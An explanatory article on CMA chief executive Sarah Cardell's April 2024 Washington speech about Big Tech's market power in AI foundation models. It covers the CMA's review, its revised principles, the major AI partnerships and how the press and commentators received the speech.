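# Sarah Cardell's April 2024 Washington speech on market power in AI

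## What led to the speech, May 2023 to April 2024

On 11 April 2024 Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gave a speech in Washington on competition in artificial intelligence. The CMA published it as *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*. Cardell argued that a few technology firms with market power in existing digital markets had the ability and the incentive to shape the markets for AI models in their own interests. She added that competition authorities should probably have reacted faster to the rise of the big digital platforms, and should apply that lesson to AI. The speech drew on a review of AI markets that the CMA had started eleven months earlier, though the review's first report had been much calmer in tone.

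### The CMA and the technology it was reviewing

The CMA is the UK's main competition and consumer protection authority, an independent government department not headed by a minister. In *The CMA's approach to digital markets regulation*, Cardell (2024) compared its remit to those of the two American competition agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The CMA's international influence has grown since the UK left the European Union, because it now reviews the British side of many global deals, which the European Commission used to do. These can include deals between two American companies.

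A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a vast, broad body of data and adaptable to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on these models. In its review report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA traced the technology back to 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, and estimated that around 160 models had been developed since then.

The value chain is the series of steps that leads to a finished AI product. To build a model, a developer needs computing power, data, skilled people and the capital to pay for them. The developer then either releases the model openly, so that others can download and modify it, or offers it through a controlled connection (an API), so that customers can use it without holding a copy. Finally, someone builds the model into a product such as a search engine or office software.

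Google, Microsoft and Amazon each own data centres, develop models and sell products that can incorporate those models. Most other developers have to get their computing power from a cloud provider, and these three companies are among the main ones. A young AI company may therefore depend on a supplier that also competes with it, and most of the CMA's concerns stem from this.

### What the CMA could do in April 2024

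Merger control lets the CMA review deals that may reduce competition and, if necessary, block or undo them. It covers only arrangements that legally count as mergers, and much of the money going into AI took other forms, such as investments tied to contracts for computing power. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), published on the day of the speech, acknowledged that some partnerships would fall outside the rules and that companies might have designed some of them to do so.

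A market investigation covers a whole market instead of a single deal. A panel of independent experts decides whether something about the market harms competition and can order remedies. One such investigation, into cloud computing, was already running when Cardell spoke. It grew out of work by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which had provisionally found that cloud customers had trouble switching suppliers or using several at once. Part of the panel's task was to assess how foundation models might affect future competition in cloud services.

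Parliament was meanwhile considering new powers in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill (the DMCC Bill). Their origin was an expert panel under Jason Furman, which the government commissioned in 2018 to recommend changes to competition rules for digital markets. Many people had come to doubt that ordinary competition law could deal with a few dominant technology firms quickly enough. Under the bill, the CMA could designate a firm as having "strategic market status" (SMS) in a particular digital activity. As Cardell explained the draft in January 2024, the firm would have to meet all of these conditions:

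- substantial and entrenched market power in an activity linked to the UK
- a position of strategic significance
- turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide, or more than £1 billion in the UK

The CMA could then impose conduct requirements on the firm, or make "pro-competition interventions" aimed at the sources of its market power. It might, for example, forbid the firm to favour its own products or require it to give competitors access to data. Cardell expected three or four SMS investigations in the first year. But in April 2024 the bill had not yet become law, and the CMA stressed in its press release for the speech that it had not even provisionally chosen which activities to look at first.

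### The review and its cautious first report

In a March 2023 white paper on AI, the UK government asked existing regulators to consider how to support innovation under five general principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. The CMA responded on 4 May with a document launching its review, also called *AI Foundation Models* (2023), with a foreword by Cardell and the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink. The review would cover three topics: barriers to entry in building models, the effect of models on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. It excluded artificial general intelligence, AI alignment, jobs, copyright and privacy, which the CMA thought other authorities or the government were better placed to address. It also excluded any detailed assessment of the supply of chips, but by April 2024 the CMA was examining competition in the specialised chips that train and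 run AI models.

The CMA gathered views from more than 70 companies, academics and other organisations and published its report on 18 September 2023. For each part of the value chain, its staff described a good outcome and a worrying one and asked what would push the market towards each. In the good outcome for model building, several independent developers compete to make the leading models, some open and some closed. In the worrying one, a handful of firms keep access to the inputs, close their models and impose unfair prices and terms.

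The CMA thought the outcome depended on questions that nobody could yet answer, including where developers would get their training data. Developers had trained popular models such as Meta's Llama 2 entirely on publicly available material, which favours newcomers. But they might exhaust that supply, which would give firms with private data an advantage. Artificial data might not be an adequate substitute, because models trained on the output of other models can get worse.

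The CMA also considered cost. It cited estimates of $4 million for the computing used to train Meta's LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters (the adjustable values that encode what a model has learned), and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion. If models had to keep growing, perhaps only the richest firms and their partners could keep competing. But many uses might not need the best model available, and open models can greatly lower the cost of entry. A university team had built a model called Alpaca for $600 on top of a leaked version of LLaMA, though it depended on Meta having paid to train the original.

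The CMA was just as undecided about the markets in which people would use the models. It recorded that some of those it consulted thought AI would strengthen the leading search engines, while others thought chatbots could replace search engines altogether.

The report was heavily hedged. A footnote called the outcomes "stylised" and said they were not predictions. The report described vibrant competition at some levels, including model development, and warned that burdensome regulation could itself lead to concentration. It suggested that where markets worked well, leaving them alone might be best. *Oops AI did it again*, by the law firm Linklaters, later summed up the approach as a wish to "guide not force" the market. *Will Big Tech dominate AI?*, by another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, described the report as largely neutral about where the market would end up.

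Many of the concerns of April 2024 were already in the September report as conditional statements, so the later change of tone was less abrupt than that reading, though fair, can make it look. The report said the CMA would be concerned if firms used leading positions elsewhere to restrict rivals' access to data, or if partnership terms stopped a developer from competing. Cardell was blunter in the CMA's press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, where she spoke of a "real risk" that a few players would come to dominate AI and said that the CMA was ready to intervene.

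### Seven principles become six

The report ended with seven proposed principles, which had no legal force of their own. The CMA wanted firms to follow them voluntarily, and said the principles would inform how it used its powers, including those in the DMCC Bill.

- **Access:** developers can get the inputs they need without undue restriction.
- **Diversity:** the market sustains a range of business models, including both open and closed models.
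- **Choice:** businesses have enough options in how they use models, whether they build one, find a partner or pay for access.
- **Flexibility:** customers can switch between models, or use several at once, as their needs change.
- **Fair dealing:** firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct such as favouring their own products or forcing customers to take one product with another.
- **Transparency:** businesses and consumers get the information about risks and limitations that they need to make informed choices.
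- **Accountability:** developers, and the firms that deploy their models, answer for what the models produce.

Cardell still listed all seven principles in January 2024, at a conference in Palo Alto during a week of meetings with American companies. By April the CMA had cut them to six by merging flexibility into choice. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), published five days after the speech, explains that both principles served the same objective, which was choice in how to develop, release and deploy models. The combined principle still covers switching and the risk of getting locked in to one provider.

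The consultation had also made switching between models look less simple. In 2023 companies had told the CMA that they found it fairly easy. When the CMA sought more detail, most of those it asked had never switched provider, so the earlier reports were weak evidence. Some also doubted that models with different designs and training data could ever be interoperable. The CMA accepted that switching would always take some technical effort, and concentrated on unnecessary barriers put up by firms.

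Other principles changed less. The CMA widened diversity to cover types of model as well as business models, and it added to the fair dealing principle that firms should not use partnerships or vertical integration (one company working at several levels of the value chain) to shield themselves from competition. In Washington, Cardell described the six principles as the list the CMA had proposed the previous September, and *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Marinova, 2024) likewise attributes six principles to the 2023 report. Anyone who reads the documents out of order could therefore mistake the revised list for the original.

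### The deals that had caught regulators' attention

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the biggest. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $1.5 billion in January 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA gives the total as $13 billion, slightly more than the sum of these rounds. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI with cloud computing and gave it a route to customers by putting OpenAI's models into Bing, Windows and Office. It was the only outside company to offer the models through its own cloud platform. On 8 December 2023 the CMA invited comments on the partnership, a first step towards deciding whether merger control applied to it.

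In early 2024, Microsoft also invested in Mistral, a French developer, and announced a partnership to offer Mistral's new flagship model on its cloud. Mistral had made its name with open models but released its newest ones under paid licences, the sort of shift that the diversity principle was meant to help detect. Google and Amazon also distributed Mistral's models, so it was not tied to Microsoft alone. Tsoi and Ghosh (2024), in *U.K.'s antitrust watchdog sounds the alarm over Big Tech AI grip*, reported that the EU was monitoring the partnership but saw no immediate concerns.

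The other move involved Inflection AI, a start-up in which Microsoft had already invested as part of a $1.3 billion funding round. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, who was to lead a new consumer AI team. This is awkward for a merger authority, because a company that hires a rival's people can gain much of what it would have got by buying the rival, and there is no obvious purchase to review.

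Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had two large backers. Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in 2024. Google had invested earlier and expanded its partnership with Anthropic in November 2023. The size of Google's investment is less clear. The CMA's 2023 report gives $450 million, but the Reuters story behind that figure describes it as the total Anthropic raised, which may have included money from other investors. Having two rival backers may leave a developer freer than having one, but it also gives two of the largest cloud companies a stake in the same challenger.

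In January, Cardell had said that such deals gave developers scarce computing power and brought new models to customers faster. But she was concerned that the companies with the critical inputs often also held profitable positions in markets that AI might disrupt, which gave them a reason to steer the technology away from disrupting those markets. She also passed on complaints that smaller start-ups struggled to get comparable deals.

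American officials were asking similar questions, and in January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the relationships that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft had formed with AI developers.

Washington was therefore a natural place for Cardell to speak, and the Spring Meeting was an obvious occasion. The antitrust section of the American Bar Association, the national association of US lawyers, holds the meeting every year. Those attending include economists, academics, competition lawyers from law firms and companies, and officials from competition agencies in the US and abroad. The 72nd meeting, in 2024, included a Chair's Showcase on foundation models. Cardell opened it with prepared remarks and then took questions.

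## What Cardell argued in Washington on 11 April 2024

The session was titled "Hope or Horror: The Big AI Debate". Camacho Castillo (2024), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached the conference agenda to his report on the meeting. The other speakers were Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia; the economist Avi Goldfarb; Ritu Agarwal, of Johns Hopkins's business school; and Chris Lewis, head of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Richard Boulware, a federal judge, judged the debate. The speakers debated whether competition rules around the world were good enough for AI, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Five Takeaways from the ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting*.

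The published text contains Cardell's opening remarks, four charts and her answers to two questions. The CMA made the same argument at greater length in its update paper later that day, and most of the evidence is in the technical report that followed.

### From market power to influence over AI

Cardell's central claim was about ability and incentive, which competition authorities routinely look at when they ask whether a firm might shut out its rivals. Put in steps, the argument of Cardell and her second chart runs roughly like this:

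1. A few firms have strong positions in critical inputs, such as computing power and data. Some of them also control access points, such as phones, search engines and office software.
2. This gives them the ability to steer the new markets. They can make inputs harder for rivals to get, or put their own models in front of users they already have.
3. AI might disrupt the markets in which these firms are now powerful, which gives them an incentive to steer.
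4. If they succeed, they protect their old positions and extend their power into new markets. That may strengthen their hold on inputs and access points, and the process can repeat.

The CMA gave an example of the last step. A firm with exclusive access to a leading model could use it to improve a product that generates a lot of data, then use that data to build better models.

Her first chart placed five companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, or "GAMMA") in nine parts of the value chain:

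| Part of the value chain | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Apple | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Data | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Model development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partnerships and agreements | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Model release | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Search | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Social media | | | | | Yes |
| Mobile ecosystems | Yes | | | Yes | |
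| PC operating systems and productivity software | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

Google is the clearest case. It rents out computing power, holds large amounts of data, develops the Gemini models and distributes its own and other companies' models through a platform called Vertex AI. It can also put Gemini in its search engine, mobile operating system and office software. A start-up that wanted to build an AI search engine might have to rent computers from Google and reach its users through Google's phone software while competing with Google Search. Google would have the means and a reason to hinder that start-up.

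The argument fits the other four firms less evenly. Amazon appears only where firms make and distribute models, although the chart has no row for online shopping or smart speakers. Apple has two access points but no entry for computing power or data. Only Google, Microsoft and, to a lesser extent, Meta have both an input and an access point on the chart, which is consistent with Cardell's statement that "some of these firms" were in this position.

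The CMA called the chart illustrative and non-exhaustive, and a "yes" indicates only that a firm is present. The chart therefore marks Apple, whose recent models were Ferret and MM1, the same as Google in model development. The "release" row presumably covers platforms that distribute models, since it omits Meta, which had published its Llama models openly.

A larger problem is that a firm with the ability and incentive to withhold inputs from AI developers has not necessarily done so. Cardell did not accuse any company of this, and she used "could" and "may" in her key sentences. Some of the evidence weighed against her concerns. Amazon's platform, Bedrock, offered models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Mistral alongside Amazon's own, and Google's platform offered Anthropic's Claude 3. The CMA itself wrote that several developers were "competing intensely" for investment and talent, but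 it doubted that this competition would last and noted that the platforms might later become a way to control distribution.

The incentive to shut out rivals is also less clear than the chart suggests. A cloud company that turns away an AI developer loses a paying customer, and an incumbent that feels threatened can respond by improving its own product. Whether shutting out a rival would be profitable depends on the size of these effects, which Cardell did not estimate. Her argument is a good reason to investigate these firms, but it is well short of a finding against them.

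Cardell conceded that the largest firms probably had an important role to play, that they brought resources and expertise, and that some had driven innovation themselves. But she argued that people would benefit more if these firms faced competition, both from independent developers and from each other. Otherwise she expected less choice, lower quality and higher prices. She also worried about resilience, because finance, healthcare and defence could end up dependent on a handful of suppliers if they all came to rely on AI.

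### Restricted inputs

The first risk Cardell described was that firms controlling critical inputs would restrict access to them. A challenger without computing power, data or skilled people cannot build a competitive model. Cardell added that without a capable model, it also cannot build a rival to an incumbent's search engine or office software. A firm could therefore protect its existing products by withholding these inputs from challengers.

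The evidence was strongest for computing power. Developers told the CMA that they had trouble getting the most advanced chips, and press reports put the wait for Nvidia's H100 at up to a year. Some of those the CMA consulted blamed limited manufacturing capacity, so the shortage did not by itself show that anyone was restricting access. Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all released or announced competing chips. That might weaken Nvidia's position, though three of the five are the big cloud companies that Cardell was already worried about.

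The case was weaker for data. The CMA understood that no single source was a "must-have", and Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had all used artificial data in recent models. Smaller models were also reducing the need for computing power. Microsoft reported that its Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on certain tests. The CMA's concern about data was mostly that, in future, large firms might sign exclusive deals with data owners, or legal limits on collecting text from the web might favour companies that already had data or could afford to buy it.

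On the "talent wars", Cardell accepted that firms are free to hire in a competitive market, but thought competition would suffer if challengers could no longer hire and keep the few people able to build AI models. She also said that authorities should watch for hiring arrangements that have a similar effect to buying the whole company. This fits Microsoft's recent hiring of most of Inflection's staff, although she named neither company.

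The CMA's main example of the bidding for researchers doesn't fit Cardell's argument well, because the younger company was recruiting from the incumbent, though with Microsoft's backing. OpenAI had reportedly offered Google's researchers pay packages of $10 million, and Google responded with stock grants worth millions. Another company gave the CMA a better argument when it said that top engineers choose employers for their resources. If so, whoever has the most computing power will tend to attract the top engineers too.

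Cardell accepted that some concentration of inputs might be inevitable. She pointed to work already under way on this risk: the cloud market investigation, the examination of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and a study of competition in AI chips. She added that the CMA might consider computing power when it chose its first investigations under the DMCC Bill. These were all inquiries, and she did not propose a remedy.

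### Distorted choice for users

The second risk concerned the products through which people reach AI. Cardell thought people and businesses would choose AI services largely based on what they already used and knew, which would give a lot of influence to the companies that provide phones, search engines, office software and cloud tools for programmers.

The CMA described several ways to use that influence. A firm might preinstall its own AI service, bundle it with another product, or make it work better with the firm's other software than a rival's service could. Microsoft's Copilot assistant was already part of its main products, and Google was using its own model to generate answers in search. A firm might also get a leading model on exclusive terms, leaving competing products with a worse one.

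Users often want integration, and the CMA accepted that it could bring innovation and efficiency. An assistant that can read the document on the screen is more useful than one that cannot, but the same connection may make a competing assistant harder to adopt. To tell a better product from an unfair advantage, an authority would have to examine whether rivals could get equivalent access and whether users could easily switch. Cardell did not attempt this for any particular product.

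AI adoption was also at an early stage. Ofcom had found that 31% of UK adults had used a generative AI tool, and official statistics suggested that about 15% of businesses were using some form of AI. ChatGPT was among the most popular tools, and OpenAI had built its audience without owning a phone operating system or search engine. Controlling an existing route to users was clearly an advantage, but a new company could still reach the public without one.

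Cardell announced the least about this risk. Mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software were possible subjects for investigation under the DMCC Bill, but the CMA had not yet chosen among them.

### Partnerships that extend power

Cardell's most quoted figure was her count of over 90 partnerships and strategic investments, which she called an "interconnected web". They involved the five companies on her first chart plus Nvidia, a group the CMA calls "GAMMAN". Her third risk was that firms with power in existing markets would use such ties to influence AI developers, and so entrench their positions or extend them into neighbouring markets.

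The number covers a wide range of arrangements. The CMA explained in its technical report that it had gone back to 2019 and relied on public information. Its maps covered any relationship that one of the companies had publicly described as a "partnership" or "collaboration", including some that the parties had not yet completed. The partners included model developers, data owners, toolmakers and companies that put models into products. Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI was in the same category as Meta's data deal with Shutterstock and Google's agreement to distribute Mistral's models.

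Most of the deals on the CMA's list did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more, and many were probably harmless. The CMA left out several of Apple's AI investments because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models.

Such a count shows that the six companies were widely connected, but gives very little information about harm. Many of the links may have helped competition. A developer that can sell its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft depends less on any one of them. The CMA also often found several of the six investing in the same developer, as Microsoft and Nvidia did with Inflection, and this may leave the developer freer than it would be with a single backer.

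Cardell did not claim that the number proved harm. She said that partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers, that they could benefit competition, and that the CMA had to judge each on its own facts. She presented four factors that would make the CMA more concerned, which do more to support her case than the total does:

- One of the partners has power over an important input.
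- The models involved are highly capable, or likely to become so.
- One of the partners has power in a market where people use, or could use, the models.
- One partner gains influence over the other's decisions, particularly if they exchange information and their interests become aligned.

Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership plausibly met all four factors. An agreement to list a small developer's model on a cloud platform might meet only the first. The CMA called the factors indicative and expected to revise them with experience. It did not weight them, so a company could not use them to predict whether its deal would be acceptable.

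Cardell announced closer monitoring and a "step up" in the use of merger control. Part of her reason was that some deals were so complex and opaque that the CMA might not be able to assess them without its merger powers. She said the reviews would help the CMA learn which deals the law covered and when they caused problems, and argued that companies would benefit from the clarity too. She acknowledged that some of the deals might raise no concerns, and that merger control might be unable to fix some of those that did.

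### The fear of acting too late

Cardell said that the sector was moving at a "whirlwind pace", with new models, investments, partnerships, hirings and "in some cases firings". The CMA cited a Stanford University count of over 120 models released between September 2023 and March 2024, which brought the total to more than 330. Cardell was worried because she saw the same few firms turning up in more and more parts of the value chain, although the number of new models on its own looks like healthy competition.

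Cardell then asked whether, over the previous 10 to 15 years, competition authorities could or should have better predicted the pace and scale of digital change. She also asked whether they could have responded faster to the large platforms and recognised earlier that their tools needed adapting. With hindsight, she thought the answer was "almost certainly 'yes'". This was unusually frank for the head of a competition authority, and it turned her description of risks into a case for acting early.

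Crofts (2024) reported in *Hot takes from the ABA's 2024 Antitrust Spring Meeting* that other regulators at the conference shared Cardell's fear that today's big digital firms would quickly become entrenched in AI. One said they saw only monopolies in AI.

Cardell's argument is urgent because she claims that technology markets can "tip quickly". A market tips when one firm, or a few, gets so far ahead that better or cheaper rivals can no longer catch up. If a market tips before an authority finishes investigating, the authority has to try to reopen it, which is usually much harder than keeping it open.

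It was unclear whether AI markets work this way. The CMA was more careful than Cardell was in her short remark, and named conditions that would make tipping more likely: large advantages from having more data, a high degree of personalisation, and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. It said that some AI products might have none of these features, though some markets adopting AI already had them. One company suggested to the CMA that models might learn from users' feedback and so improve as they gained users. Another replied, in effect, that it could not currently retrain its models that way and that doing so would be very expensive.

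Two other differences cast doubt on the analogy with earlier platforms. Running a model for many users takes a lot of computing power, so growth costs more than it did for a social network. Some businesses were also already using several models at once, which makes it harder for one supplier to lock them in. But Google and Facebook had to build their audiences from scratch, while the incumbents in AI began with billions of users and much of the infrastructure. The AI market could therefore concentrate faster than the earlier markets did, even with weaker network effects.

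Lent and Schwartz (2024), in *ABA's 2024 Antitrust Spring Meeting*, report that a panelist at the same session drew a different historical contrast. The panelist argued that the US government had begun the internet without a particular profit motive, whereas profit-seeking companies had driven AI. This does little to weaken Cardell's comparison, which was with the later commercial platforms. The panelist also used the contrast to argue for more intervention, including a specialist agency for AI.

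Cardell drew a lesson from history but did not name a case in which faster action would have produced a better market. Early action can also go wrong, because an authority that blocks a partnership too soon may cut off the money or computing power that a challenger needs. She did say that technology had brought enormous benefits and that the outcome in AI was uncertain, and she called the CMA's task "a fine balance".

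### Safety

On speed, Cardell worried that markets would settle before regulators acted. She did not argue that AI's capabilities were outrunning efforts to make it safe. Lewis Silkin's *AI apocalypse or market domination* (2024), a law firm's note on the update paper, drew the same distinction, stating that the CMA was not predicting the end of humanity.

Cardell began by saying that the CMA had been "curious" when it started the work and now had "real concerns" about competition. The CMA put a shortened version of this line at the top of its press release. She said that AI could also make it easier to treat consumers unfairly, but that she had no time to go into it. Safety came up only when someone asked her about other policy concerns. Safety and security were outside the CMA's direct remit, though she saw two connections.

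Cardell argued that having many different models might limit the damage when something goes wrong. She noted that AI can automate harms and spread them on an industrial scale, and called a plurality of models, "with appropriate safeguards", a helpful mitigation. This makes sense for accidental faults, since a single flaw would affect every bank if they all relied on one model. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because someone looking for a model with weak safeguards has more to choose from. Much therefore depends on the safeguards, which she did not describe.

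Cardell also argued that safety rules might themselves reduce competition. She welcomed the development of safety standards, but pointed out that the largest technology companies were heavily involved in writing them and said the standards should not block challengers. The CMA repeated its 2023 warning about burdensome regulation and endorsed a House of Lords committee's call for the government to make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. It also thought that proportionate safety rules could help competition by giving people more confidence in AI products, and that competition could push companies to make their models safer and more reliable.

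## How press, companies and antitrust commentators received it

Journalists mostly covered the speech and the update paper as one story and relied heavily on the CMA's press release. The companies Cardell had named said little in public. A trade association, law firms and researchers responded at greater length, but most of them addressed the CMA's papers rather than the speech.

### One line in most of the reports

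Almost every report quoted Cardell's remark that the CMA had been "curious" and now had "real concerns". She made it in reply to a question after her prepared remarks, and began it with "I think it's fair to say". In its press release, the CMA dropped that opening and changed "watching developments very closely" to "having watched". Most outlets printed the edited version, evidently taken from the release. They included Bloomberg, in a report by Tsoi and Ghosh, Computer Weekly, in *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*, and the Press Association, whose story LBC published as *Growing concerns over AI foundation model market, competition regulator says* (2024). The Register used the spoken words, judging by a copy of its report reposted by Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity firm.

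The reports differed more in what they put first. Tsoi and Ghosh opened with the investments and the worry that companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft were using them to entrench their market power. TechCrunch's headline, *UK's antitrust enforcer sounds the alarm over Big Tech's grip on GenAI*, was almost the same as Bloomberg's, but its story moved quickly to the five firms that kept reappearing across the value chain. Computer Weekly led with six companies that "could" undermine openness and fairness, and the Press Association led with the power of a handful of firms. Both also explained why the CMA was worried by including Cardell's argument about ability and incentive.

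The American outlet GZERO Media opened *A web of antitrust woes* by reporting that authorities in the US, the UK and Europe were all looking into the same kind of deal. It quoted Cardell on restricted inputs but left out the "curious" line. It also wrongly said that the UK "joined the party" on 11 April. The CMA had started its review eleven months earlier.

American outlets gave slightly more space to the investments and to inquiries in other jurisdictions, while British outlets gave slightly more to what the CMA might do next. But The Register, which is British, also covered that week's meeting of EU and US officials. Exaggerated reports appeared in both countries.

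### Reports that went further than Cardell

Thurrott reported in *UK CMA Issues Warning on Big Tech Dominance of AI* that the CMA had warned that Big Tech's dominance of AI was anticompetitive and that six companies had "orchestrated" it. Cardell alleged neither, and spoke only of what incumbents could do. The site also omitted a "don't" when it paraphrased her call for early action, which makes regulators appear to want a small number of firms to control AI.

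Thurrott quoted the passage that comes closest to an accusation, in which Cardell said incumbents had used their market power to obstruct smaller competitors and had exploited people through harmful design and anti-competitive bundling. But she was describing the digital markets of the previous 10 to 15 years. She named no company and immediately said that the outcome in AI was uncertain.

ITPro's *UK competition watchdog says it has "very real concerns"* reported that the CMA had warned that just six companies controlled the sector. Six is the number of firms in Cardell's count of over 90 partnerships, but having partnerships is far from controlling a market. The phrase "very real concerns" appears in neither the speech nor the press release. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* similarly described the models as "controlled by" a small number of firms.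 Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the large number of new models released that winter, many of them open.

Bicheno (2024) made a different mistake in *UK probes US big tech dominance of AI*, writing that the CMA feared the companies "could act as a cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, and Cardell did not allege any such agreement. She was mainly worried about a firm using its strength at one level of the value chain to gain power at another, and she wanted "sharp-edged competition" between the largest incumbents. Bicheno's reading has some basis, because rivals that invest in the same start-ups might well compete less fiercely.

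Interface's *UK watchdog highlights real concerns over AI models including Chat-GPT* (2024) mentioned copyright and job losses, then presented the "whirlwind pace" of development as the CMA's objection. In the speech, Cardell used the phrase as a description and called the developments exciting, but she was concerned about their direction. The CMA may have encouraged the misreading, because the first bullet point of its press release put its "growing concerns" and the "whirlwind pace" in the same sentence.

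The timing also made it easier to confuse the speech's concerns with AI safety. Within days, the Financial Times quoted a source saying that UK officials were exploring regulation of the most powerful models. Global Relay's *Risks of market dominance in AI inject urgency into UK regulatory approach* treated that news and the speech as parts of one change in the British approach. Linklaters also connected them, but explained that the government's possible rules were about safety, which could conflict with competition. For example, open models help competition but may carry safety risks.

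### What companies and officials said

Microsoft gave the only substantive reply that Tsoi and Ghosh reported from the six companies. A spokesperson welcomed the report's "clarity and transparency" and said Microsoft looked forward to working with the CMA on applying the principles. Microsoft committed itself to little and did not address the claim that firms like it had a reason to hold back competitors, even though the CMA was already examining its partnership with OpenAI.

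Nvidia declined to comment. Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta had not replied by the time Bloomberg published its story.

The Register doubted that the speech would alarm large AI companies. Its article, as reposted by Red Sky Alliance, pointed to a January 2024 filing in which Microsoft had already warned investors that AI could bring legal liability and regulatory action. That warning covered copyright, privacy, new AI laws and much else, so it is weak evidence of how seriously Microsoft took the CMA. The Register expected lobbyists to benefit in any case. The non-profit OpenSecrets had counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 30 in 2017.

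Douglas Dick, head of emerging technology risk at KPMG, a consultancy outside the six, told ITPro that the firm welcomed any recommendations from the CMA on AI competition. He said a diverse market would be key to innovation and would make AI easier to adopt.

Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, made similar points on the day of the speech, telling Bloomberg Television that she saw "a lot of entrenched market power" in technology and that regulators had to make sure AI became "a competitive new world". At talks between EU and US competition officials in Washington that week, she said it was essential to anticipate the challenges of AI and cloud computing. Bicheno quoted her American counterparts at the talks. Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said AI was adding to the threat from "dominant digital gatekeepers", and Lina Khan, chair of the Federal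 Trade Commission, called for authorities to share what they had learned.

None of the three was replying to Cardell in these remarks. The Register wrote that Vestager "echoed" her, but the two more likely sounded alike because all these authorities were already looking at the same companies.

### Whether the CMA was moving too early

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, objected the next day. Its senior UK director, Matt Sinclair, warned the CMA not to "intervene prematurely" in a fast-moving market (CCIA, 2024). He argued that partnerships often let companies combine different capabilities and innovate faster, and asked for case-by-case analysis.

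Cardell had accepted both points in her speech, so she and Sinclair differed mainly on timing. Sinclair thought rapid change called for caution, while Cardell thought authorities should hurry because a market might tip before they could act. CCIA also cited a study by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which found that the generative AI market was still competitive across Europe. That finding doesn't resolve Cardell's concern about where the market was heading, since a market can be competitive shortly before it tips.

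The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had taken the same side when the CMA launched its review. It urged the CMA to "go slow, not act now", and compared the review to investigating search engines in 1996, when AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Infoseek were popular (ITIF, 2023). Google, which was not yet a company in 1996, later overtook all four.

The analogy works well as an argument against reining in whoever currently makes the best models, but less well against Cardell's later argument about firms with power in neighbouring markets. The closest equivalent in 1996 was Microsoft, which controlled the operating system on most personal computers. The US government sued it two years later for using that position against a competing browser.

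The Centre for European Reform, a think tank writing about competition authorities in general, took a position between the two. It saw little reason to force radical changes on the market, given the number of promising start-ups and the competition between large firms. In its view, a period of dominance could be a fair reward for innovation, and investors in start-ups needed the chance of large profits. But it wanted authorities to ensure that AI investment was sustainable.

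The think tank also noted that large technology firms had provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that small AI companies raised in 2023. The figure suggests that blocking such deals could leave start-ups short of money, but also that start-ups depend heavily on the companies they might otherwise displace. In answer to investors, Cardell said she expected more merger reviews to provide clarity.

By June, a guest writer was warning in UKTN's *Over-regulating Big Tech is a risk to British AI startups* (2024) that eagerness to nurture British AI had given way to scrutiny. The writer credited the CMA with flexibility because it had dropped its inquiry into Microsoft and Mistral. Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024) wrote *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* on behalf of that American research centre, but they were responding to the CMA's later request for views on AI partnerships,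 not to the speech.

### How competition lawyers read it

Linklaters noted the CMA's "decidedly sterner tone" and questioned its concern, since the release of new models by so many different firms would appear, on its face, to show competition "working very well". The CMA's answer was that this competition might not last. Both can be true, because the number of models measures how easy it is to enter the market, but is weak evidence of whether a newcomer can afford to stay at the front or reach users without going through an incumbent.

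Linklaters also thought the new label "GAMMAN" mattered more than it might seem. British competition authorities have used such labels before, including the "big four" supermarkets and the "big six" energy suppliers, and the firm warned that they are hard to get rid of once they are widely used. The firm took the addition of Nvidia as a sign that the chipmaker would face much more scrutiny. However, Nvidia is an odd fit for Cardell's main argument. It was the leading supplier of a critical input, but she left it out of her chart of firms across the value chain, and it had no search engine, phone operating system or office software through which to steer users.

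The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin made the most detailed challenge, though it was writing about the CMA's papers, not the speech. It summed up the CMA's concerns as "all about vertical integration" and thought it might be hasty to expect AI to repeat the history of earlier technology markets. It argued that telephone networks and packaged software had suited vertically integrated companies, but that AI models were different because businesses could adapt them, small models could beat large ones at particular tasks, and some could run on a phone without cloud computing. At least 52 of the models released between September 2023 and March 2024 were open, while 21 were closed or limited.

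This is a serious argument, and the CMA agreed that open models were important for competition, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Gilbert + Tobin argued that developers did not need their own computing power because they could rent it from cloud providers, but Cardell was worried about that very dependence. The firm also thought that a new Federal Trade Commission ban on non-compete clauses might stop incumbents from locking in skilled staff, but a federal court struck the ban down in August 2024, before it took effect. Gilbert + Tobin accepted that the CMA's concerns were "certainly not baseless".

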